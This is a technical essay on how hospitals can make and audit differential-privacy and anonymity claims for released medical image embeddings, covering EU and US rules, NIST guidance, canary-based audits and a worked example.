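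Neither EDPB text gives a value of ε that makes a risk insignificant. Suppose a model was trained only on patients with cancer, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular patient's data were used. Under pure DP, access to the model can raise this probability to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. The 52.5% limit strongly supports a claim of anonymity, and the 99.97% limit gives it almost no support. At 73%, an authority could reasonably accept or reject the claim, depending on who can access the model and what they already know.

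### What could an American expert certify?

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the American rule in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. The rule's simpler route, safe harbor, requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier. UC Davis Health reproduces part of the list, which includes telephone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints". The last item covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient.

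The list does not mention radiographs or embeddings. One could argue that an embedding is a biometric identifier or a unique characteristic if it can single out a patient among thousands, but the wording is unclear on this. The condition about actual knowledge may not help much. In its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), the US health department (HHS) states that knowing about published re-identification studies does not by itself amount to actual knowledge. A hospital could therefore read that Bajar and colleagues linked most of the brain scans in their tests and still rely on safe harbor. Safe harbor was designed for names and numbers in records, so it is a weak test for learned features.

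The other route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that "the risk is very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical limit for a very small risk.

HHS discusses codes derived from patient data, which are similar to embeddings. A hospital may release such codes if an expert finds that they meet the standard. The codes can come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data into a scrambled string, as long as the hospital keeps the function's key secret. A public encoder has no secret key. An embedding is also easier for an attacker to match than a hash, because a different scan of the same patient may be enough, whereas matching a hash requires exactly the same input.

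An expert could still certify a limited claim, for example that a research group working on a secure server, with no other scans of the patients, has only a very small chance of identifying anyone. The expert would need to explain why the group is unlikely to obtain such scans, and should set a date for reviewing the decision. The same finding would be much harder to justify for embeddings on a public website, where the anticipated recipients include other hospitals that have treated the same patients.

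Local DP could support a broader certificate. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the right patient could reach at most about 1 in 3,700. This limit would hold whatever other scans the attacker could use, provided the starting chance already accounts for them. But an embedding released at ε = 1 would be of little use for diagnosing that patient.

### The evidence a hospital has to keep

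Both systems require the hospital to explain who might try to identify patients, what they could use, and why they would probably fail. Neither requires a mathematical proof, since whether a risk is insignificant or very small is a matter of judgement. Neither accepts diagnostic accuracy as evidence of anonymity, and the failure rate of one attack is only part of the evidence needed.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB lists documents that authorities should ideally check, including the threat model, the measures taken at each stage of the model's life, and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. The EDPB also mentions the ratio of training data to model parameters, because this can affect how much a model memorises. If the documents don't allow an authority to confirm that the protection was effective, it can find that a hospital has breached its duty of accountability,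 even if nobody has identified a patient.

A correct DP proof can strengthen this file because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The hospital would still have to show that the proof covers the right patients, that the software matches it, and that ε is small enough given who will have access.

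## What must a rigorous privacy claim for medical representations state, prove and test?

Regulators expect a hospital to document why attackers are unlikely to identify its patients, but they give little guidance on how to check a mathematical guarantee. NIST covers this in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The public draft (Near and Darais, 2023) arranges the parts of a differential privacy (DP) guarantee as a pyramid, with epsilon at the top, followed by the unit of privacy, the correctness of the algorithm, data security, and the assumptions about whom to trust. Each part depends on the ones below it. If thieves copy the original scans, a correct proof about the released data no longer protects the patients. According to NIST, the final version makes the draft's wording more precise.

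### Nine requirements

The guidelines cover DP in general. For learned medical features, a rigorous formal claim needs nine parts:

1. The object released. The hospital has to list everything that leaves the building, including labels, ages, dates and the encoder. Near and Darais point out that DP for one release does nothing for another release from the same data. If a hospital publishes noisy embeddings next to exact ages, the ages have no protection.
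2. The people protected, and the unit. The guarantee may cover the patients in the file or those whose scans trained the encoder, and it may cover one image or everything from one patient. Near and Darais consider this choice more important in many ways than epsilon, and they recommend protecting the whole person by default.
3. The attacker's knowledge. DP allows for any outside information, but central DP assumes that the staff who hold the raw scans are trustworthy. A guarantee that assumes a population distribution also has to say what the attacker doesn't know.
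4. A randomised mechanism. The claim has to say which step adds noise, and of what kind. Without randomness, epsilon is infinite for any release that depends on the scan.
5. A proved sensitivity bound. The bound has to cover every possible input, and it has to use the measure of distance that suits the noise. ADePT's proof failed because it used the wrong one.
6. An account of every step that depends on patient data. These steps include training the encoder, choosing the clipping limit and picking the best of several models. The hospital can use public data for them or count them against the privacy budget, but the second option needs its own sensitivity bound, which CANAL lacked.
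7. The total over repeated releases. A corrected file, next year's update and another hospital's release can all add to one patient's privacy loss. If the hospital answers queries instead of publishing a file, it has to stop when the budget runs out.
8. The parameters and what they mean. Near and Darais give an example in which one guarantee can be reported as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The hospital should therefore report both numbers and the original parameter they came from. It should also translate them into attack rates, such as a limit of 0.27% on the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.
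9. Code that matches the proof. Proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them. If a program adds a small amount of noise to a very large number, the noise can disappear completely.

Most feature-space methods fail the fourth requirement, because they add no noise that covers the whole release.

Near and Darais also suggest a practical way to check the unit of privacy. The hospital describes a possible harm as two situations that an attacker wants to tell apart, such as a patient having had one chest X-ray last year or ten. The guarantee applies at its stated strength only if the two corresponding datasets are neighbours. In this example, the datasets differ in nine images from one patient, so they are neighbours under patient-level DP but not under image-level DP.

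A hospital could publish these details in a standard form. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes a prototype register that lists each system's privacy parameters, unit of privacy and deployment model. In *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (September 2025), NIST proposed hosting a public register of this kind.

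### From attack rates to a lower bound on epsilon

An audit can test whether the code and the proof are right. The auditor runs the mechanism many times with a certain record and many times without it, then attacks each result. The attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) then give a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

Suppose the attack detects the record in 20% of the runs that used it and wrongly reports it in 0.1% of the others. If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln 200, or about 5.3, so a claim of ε = 1 would be false.

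*Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which audits a method for generating synthetic data, also calculates the mirror-image bound from the attack's success at recognising that a record is absent, and reports the larger of the two bounds. In this example, the mirror-image bound is only about 0.2, so the first bound is larger.

These rates are estimates, so chance can make a safe mechanism look unsafe. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case in which an attack makes one correct detection and no false ones, so the formula gives an infinite ε. A few more runs could remove this result entirely. Auditors therefore replace the measured TPR with its lowest statistically plausible value, and the measured FPR with its highest.

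The table shows how much this matters for an attack with roughly the rates above. The last column holds with 95% confidence.

| Runs with and without the record | Correct detections | False detections | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 20 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 of each | 200 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 of each | 2,000 | 10 | 4.6 |

All three audits would refute a claim of ε = 1. But even an attack that made no mistakes in 1,000 runs of each kind could only show that ε is at least 5.6, so this kind of audit, at this size, could not refute a claim of ε = 8, however badly the mechanism leaked.

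The auditor must also choose the attack before seeing the results, since the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck. Tramèr and colleagues chose their record and threshold using separate models, which they then discarded. *Canaries in the Bank* fixes its attacks in advance and limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%. It calculates four rates for each of five test records, so dividing the 5% equally would allow 0.25% for each rate.

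### Canaries and one-run audits

Auditors usually test canaries, such as the mislabelled images that Aerni and colleagues used. Mislabelled images work well because a network can learn a wrong label only by memorising it. The canary for a patient-level guarantee should be an artificial patient with as many scans as the guarantee allows.

Training thousands of networks is too expensive for most hospitals. A one-run audit, which Steinke and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead puts many canaries into a single training run. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a version with 500 mislabelled photographs:

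1. Choose at random which canaries to include in the training data.
2. Train the network once and measure its error on all 500.
3. Guess that the canaries with the lowest errors were included and those with the highest errors were not. Make no guess about the rest.
4. Calculate a lower bound on ε from the number of correct guesses.

Suppose each canary has a 50% chance of inclusion and the auditor decides in advance to make 100 guesses. Under pure DP with ε = 1, each guess can be right at most 73% of the time. If 90 are right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6.

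One-run audits take much less computation, but they often give a looser bound. Two papers try to tighten it. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the canaries' pixels to make the canaries easier to detect. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proves that a canary's combined score over many training steps approximately follows a bell curve, and uses this to get more information from one run.

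### Errors that audits have exposed

*Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) proposed a new way to limit each example's influence on training. The method seemed to give accurate networks at very small values of ε. Tramèr and colleagues audited the published code with settings that were supposed to guarantee ε = 0.21.

They added one mislabelled handwritten digit to a standard collection of 60,000, then trained 100,000 networks with it and 100,000 without it. The attack detected the digit in 4,922 of the first group and wrongly reported it in 174 of the second. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79. Training 1,000 networks would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

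The code had divided the sensitivity by the batch size of 4,096, so it added far too little noise. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began correcting the code. Two of them, Near and Darais, later wrote NIST's guidelines, so expertise in DP is not enough to prevent such mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar errors.

They also suggest a very quick check, which the faulty code failed. If one example can change a batch's gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B examples can't be longer than B × s.

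Doing the operations in the wrong order can cause the same problem. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) examines a program that divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it. With a clipping limit of 1.5 and a batch of 128, clipping should shorten a gradient of length 10 to 1.5, and division should then reduce it to 0.012. If the program divides first, the gradient's length is 0.078, already below the limit, so clipping has no effect. The example then has almost seven times the influence it should have, and one with a longer gradient could have up to 128 times as much. The paper's one-run audit detected this error at every privacy level tested, while an earlier audit method missed it at larger claimed values of ε.

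An audit can also detect an error but understate it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested a program that clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. With only the (ε, δ) inequality, the audit's best lower bound on ε was below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. The audit showed that the protection was completely broken when it compared the attack's error rates with the whole curve that Gaussian noise should allow.

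Audits based only on a program's output don't show where an error is. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks inside the program. It runs the program on one dataset and records the results of the steps that add noise, then runs it on a neighbouring dataset, reusing those results. Anything outside the noisy steps that still changes must have leaked from the data. The tool also measures how far the inputs to each noisy step moved between the two runs, and reports an error if the distance is greater than the declared sensitivity.

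Cebere and colleagues applied it to 12 open-source DP libraries, including Opacus, a popular tool for private training, and found 13 privacy violations. Near and Darais's advice to use established libraries over custom code is still sensible, but the hospital should also test the finished program. Formal verification can prove that a program satisfies DP, but it usually requires developers to rewrite the program in a specialised language.

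### Why passing an audit proves nothing by itself

An audit can give a low result even when ε is large. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) trained networks on small photographs with a guarantee of ε = 10. In one comparison, its one-run audits gave average lower bounds of 0.72 and 0.98, and results varied widely between runs. At ε = 1, the bounds were close to zero. A hospital that measured a lower bound of 0.9 could not conclude from it that ε is 0.9, or even that it is below 10.

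DP has to hold for every possible record and dataset, but an audit tests only a few. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that if the digit they chose had not exposed the error, this would not have confirmed that the method was private. A hospital should therefore report the proved ε as its guarantee and the audit result as a separate check. Without a valid proof, a passed audit is only empirical evidence.

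### A hospital with 10,000 embeddings

Suppose a hospital wants to publish 10,000 chest X-ray embeddings from 4,000 patients, with up to eight from each. A public encoder, trained elsewhere, turns each image into 512 numbers. The file would also contain each patient's age, sex and findings.

The hospital can meet the first three requirements fairly easily. It lists all the columns, chooses the patient as the unit, and assumes that an attacker may have the encoder and named radiographs from another clinic. But the encoder adds no noise, so the file fails the fourth requirement and the hospital cannot claim DP. The hospital could change the release so that it can prove DP, or keep the individual embeddings and make a weaker claim.

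The first option is a local DP release. The hospital averages each patient's embeddings, clips the result to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise. It publishes one row per patient because eight separate embeddings would each need about 2.8 times as much noise to keep the patient's total ε the same. The hospital must also randomise the age, sex and findings, and count their privacy loss towards the total.

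The hospital could then defend the strong claim that nobody, whatever other scans they have, can learn much about any patient from that patient's row. It couldn't honestly describe the rows as useful for diagnosis, because balanced accuracy can't exceed 73% at ε = 1.

The second option is to publish an aggregate result or a trained model instead of rows. Replacing one patient changes the average of 4,000 clipped embeddings by at most 2/4,000, so the hospital can add far less noise. The table compares the two options with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, assuming the whole privacy budget goes to the embeddings. The signal has length at most 1 in every row of the table.

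| Result | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|
| One patient's embedding under local DP | 170 |
| Average of 4,000 such embeddings | 2.7 |
| Average of the original embeddings, with noise added once | 0.04 |

Averages for smaller groups are less reliable. The noise in the average embedding has a length of about 0.4 if 400 patients have a finding, but about 8 if only 20 do. The hospital would also have to add noise to the group sizes, and publishing averages for several findings would increase the noise.

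If researchers mainly want a diagnostic program, the hospital can instead publish a small classifier trained on the embeddings with patient-level DP-SGD. It could then claim that the classifier reveals little about whether any one of the 4,000 patients was in the training data, but this claim would apply only to those patients.

I expect this second option to suit most requests, but some research needs individual rows, such as a study of how patients' lungs change between visits. For such studies, the hospital could make an empirical claim and restrict access. Approved researchers would work on a secure server where they can't download the embeddings or upload other scans or embeddings to match against the hospital's.

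### The minimum evidence for an empirical claim

The hospital may alter the embeddings to make patients harder to recognise before it gives researchers access. It should then have at least the following evidence:

- Adaptive attackers. The attackers should know the method and train on altered embeddings, as the attackers in *LAPIS* trained on altered images. The hospital should report the most successful attacker and include the published ages, sexes and findings in the attack.
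- A reconstruction control. The hospital should repeat the attacks on embeddings that have gone through all the processing except the step that removes identity.
- Linkage across studies. The attackers should try to match different examinations of the same patient, preferably from different scanners and clinics, as well as matching each altered embedding to its own original. In the *LAPIS* data, 50% of images from patients with repeated examinations showed a finding, compared with 27% from patients with only one. The patients most exposed to this kind of linkage were therefore also sicker.
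- Patient-level results. The hospital should report how many patients are highly exposed and whether they have anything in common, since averages hid such patients in the data that Knolle and colleagues audited. *LAPIS* limits how many pairs each patient contributes, which prevents frequently scanned patients from dominating the average, but this does not replace a report on the worst cases.

Confidence intervals should treat patients as the unit, because several scans of one person are not independent tests. If an attacker links none of 1,000 test patients, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar patients that attacker could link is still about 0.3%, or 12 of the 4,000 in the file, and a stronger attacker might link more.

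The hospital should also decide in advance how much diagnostic accuracy it is willing to lose. *LAPIS* counted a finding as materially worse if its AUC fell by more than 0.03 and chance could not explain the drop. It applied this rule only to findings with at least 50 positive test patients, so it could not show whether rarer findings remained usable.

If the hospital leaves the embeddings unaltered, the attacks will probably succeed for many patients. The tests still help measure the risk, but the privacy claim then depends almost entirely on the access controls.

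None of this evidence justifies the word "anonymous", which suggests that attackers in general have almost no chance of identifying anyone. A more accurate statement would be: "We altered these embeddings to make patients harder to recognise. The strongest attacker we tested correctly matched 6% of patients to another of their examinations, and for 15 patients it succeeded in every attempt. Other attackers may do better. Only approved researchers can use the data, and we will repeat the tests every year." The numbers are invented, but a real statement should be just as specific.
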